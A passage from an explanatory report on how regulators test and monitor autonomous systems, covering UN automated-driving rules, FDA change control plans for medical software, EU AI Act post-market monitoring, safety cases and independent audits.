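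New abilities have a similar effect. If the shop lets its refund agent change delivery addresses, a thief could redirect someone else's parcel, and no earlier trace or test will cover this. A successful loop makes such expansions more likely, because a good record encourages the shop to trust the agent with more work. If the failure rate per conversation halves but the agent handles three times as many conversations, the number of customers harmed will still rise by half.

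## What do regulators require before and after deployment?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow an autonomous system long before there is enough real-world data to show that serious failures are rare, and what happens when the developer changes the system after deployment. The rules for driverless cars, medical software and other high-risk AI differ on both points, but all of them leave most of the testing to the developer.

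### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Negotiators wrote them in parallel to keep the technical requirements consistent, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). There are two because they belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation falls under the 1958 treaty, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under the 1998 treaty, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

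Adoption didn't put either set into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the 1998 treaty expects each country to begin incorporating some or all of a new regulation into its own rules. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing. Under the 1958 treaty, a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives members six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives a wait of about one month, which is too short for this regulation because of the six-month objection period.

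Countries are also regulating at different speeds. Britain still has to write secondary legislation under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). China told the negotiators that its national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

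### The safety case and the simulations behind it

The UN rules require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus with active signals. The argument might be that the car recognises such buses and that no other part of the system can override the stop. The evidence would have to cover both points, including what happens when a remote assistant gives the wrong answer.

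An autonomous car must be at least as safe as a hypothetical competent and careful human driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance asking each manufacturer to explain how it applies this standard (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver or describe the behaviour it expects of a good driver, so two manufacturers could meet the standard by different measures. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

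Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, and show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limitations. This documentation would help an assessor notice that a simulator omits remote assistants, but it wouldn't show how accurately the simulator represents everything else.

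Regulators can review the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. They can also evaluate the safety case and run their own confirmatory tests.

### Which live failures must a manufacturer report?

Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting in the draft:

- prompt notice of critical occurrences;
- a short-term report on critical and significant ones;
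- periodic reports on broader trends.

Reportable occurrences include failures to meet the rules' own driving requirements, one of which is to obey traffic law. Illegally passing a school bus would therefore seem to be reportable even if the car hit nobody. The existing US order is narrower because it covers only crashes. According to a notice in the Federal Register, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. None of the school-bus violations that Waymo linked to its 2025 software fault involved a collision.

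Negotiators have argued about whether a collision is a failure to meet the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to remove "collision" as an example of such a failure, because some collisions are unavoidable or somebody else's fault. The crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car is one such case. But under the proposed wording, the manufacturer would have to judge the cause of a crash before deciding whether it counted as a failure.

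Other thresholds depend on whether the vehicle's event data recorder triggers. Two industry groups, OICA and CLEPA, warn in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that this works badly for lorries and buses, whose recorders can trigger on sudden braking without a crash.

Vehicles must also carry a separate data store for automated driving. A May 2026 amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets the recording period for images to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That may be enough to show what the car did in a collision, but it could miss the cause of a school-bus violation if the car had requested advice from a remote assistant half a minute earlier.

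Periodic reports could draw on near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The European Commission presented research on near-miss measures in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a US collection of driving records. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rate a crash as riskier than an ordinary stretch of driving about 88% of the time. This measure would not detect a car that kept a safe distance but ignored a school bus's stop arm.

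### Must the manufacturer act on what it finds?

The rules require continuous monitoring and improvement, so a manufacturer's work on its safety case doesn't end at approval. The extent of this duty is less settled. The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every reported occurrence but wouldn't have to find a corrective action for each one. After weighing the consequences of a change, manufacturers could also close the case on an occurrence without making every correction they had identified.

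This is sensible up to a point, since an unnecessary fix can introduce a worse fault. But it also allows a manufacturer to analyse a live finding properly and then change neither the car nor its tests. A stronger rule would require the manufacturer to record why it did not change the car, and to add the case to its regression tests anyway.

Negotiators have been working on guidance for turning reported occurrences into test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The whole guidance document is still a draft, and it could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

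### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and expects to retrain it for two more types of scanner. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts:

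1. A description of each planned change, in this case retraining on scans from the two named scanners.
2. A protocol that sets out which data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results the new version must achieve, and how the update will reach hospitals.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Under the plan, the company can release the retrained version if it meets the agreed standard, but not if it detects too few strokes, whatever the reason. The company also can't use the plan to turn the device into one that detects lung cancer, because the device must keep its intended use.

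The pass condition is therefore set before anyone sees the new version's results, which gives the developer one less way to fool itself. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so fixing an unexpected live failure may need a new application.

The FDA receives reports of individual incidents, not a continuous feed of live results. Under its general reporting rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths.

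### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use, and to use it to check that the systems still comply with the Act. The data may come from the organisations that use the systems. Providers must also write a monitoring plan for each system and keep it with the system's technical documents.

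The duty is broad but applies only to high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring but probably not handling ordinary refunds. Driverless cars fall under separate vehicle law. The EU already has an approval rule for fully automated vehicles, which provides for checks on virtual toolchains and for reporting in-use data to the approval authorities (EUR-Lex).

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 72 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

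Article 72 doesn't require providers to send their monitoring data to anyone, but Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A developer who rushes out a fix without keeping the old version could break this rule.

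| | UN driving rules | FDA change plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees live data | The manufacturer; authorities receive reports | The manufacturer; the FDA receives reports and can inspect records | The provider; authorities receive incident reports and can request documents |
| What triggers a report | Critical or significant occurrences, including failures to meet driving requirements | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | A serious incident linked to the system |
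| How soon | Promptly for critical occurrences, then short-term and periodic reports | 30 days, or five working days for urgent cases | 15 days, or ten or two for the gravest cases |
| Is a changed system tested again? | The manufacturer must keep its safety case valid; under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority can require new tests | Yes, by the manufacturer under the agreed protocol; significant changes outside the plan need a new FDA review | A substantial modification needs a new assessment, but changes planned in the original assessment don't count as one |

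### Why not set a fixed driving test?

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and live reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Pass/fail tests do have advantages, since they treat every manufacturer alike and give results the public can understand.

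Once regulators publish a test, developers can tune their cars to it, so it is no longer a held-out test. Developers can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran its diesel cars' pollution controls fully only during the test. Even without cheating, a test would cover only a small part of what a car meets on the road, and regulators would have to keep revising it as manufacturers moved into new cities or weather.

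The developer can update a safety case as the system goes through these changes. A safety case also requires the developer to connect evidence to a claim. If the developer cites a million simulated miles, for example, an assessor can ask how many of them included a stopped school bus.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further, with a management system for AI that would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and control changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal's aims include avoiding product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates. Waymo's school-bus fault is a good reason to be cautious about skipping these checks, because good procedures alone might not have revealed what that software update would do beside a bus.

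### Can outsiders check the developer's evidence?

Consumer Reports' main objection is that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become the manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself. The developer chooses the scenarios, builds the simulator, labels the failures and writes the argument. It can mislead a regulator without lying if it leaves out a situation it never thought of.

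Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose movement in a simulator, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure, which also set off several alarms. The test results supported the safety assessment, but they came from an easier situation than the one the pilots faced.

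Audits are a partial remedy. Auditors are much more likely to find a gap if they can pick traces at random, rerun old versions and add secret scenarios. If they read only the documents that a company supplies, they will mostly learn whether those documents are complete. Auditors also need requirements they can check. In September 2026, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no provisions for assessing them.

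Some systems will be hard to audit even with full access. Japan has raised concerns that when a single AI model handles everything in a car from perception to decisions, investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. For such cars, results from auditor-designed tests should count for more than the developer's explanation of how the model works.

Data recorders make it harder for a company to dispute what happened in a particular incident. They don't show how common such incidents are, so Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven alongside crashes. It also wants reports to state whether remote assistance was involved, which would have distinguished the January 2026 failure in Austin from the earlier ones.

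The strongest check on a developer's monitoring is evidence the developer never controlled. School-bus cameras gave regulators violations to investigate after Waymo had released its fix, and researchers can test chat models on public conversations such as WildChat. These sources are incomplete and can't replace the developer's own records, but a regulator can compare the two. If a city's cameras recorded 20 violations and the manufacturer reported eight in the same places and months, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the monitoring that the whole safety case relies on.
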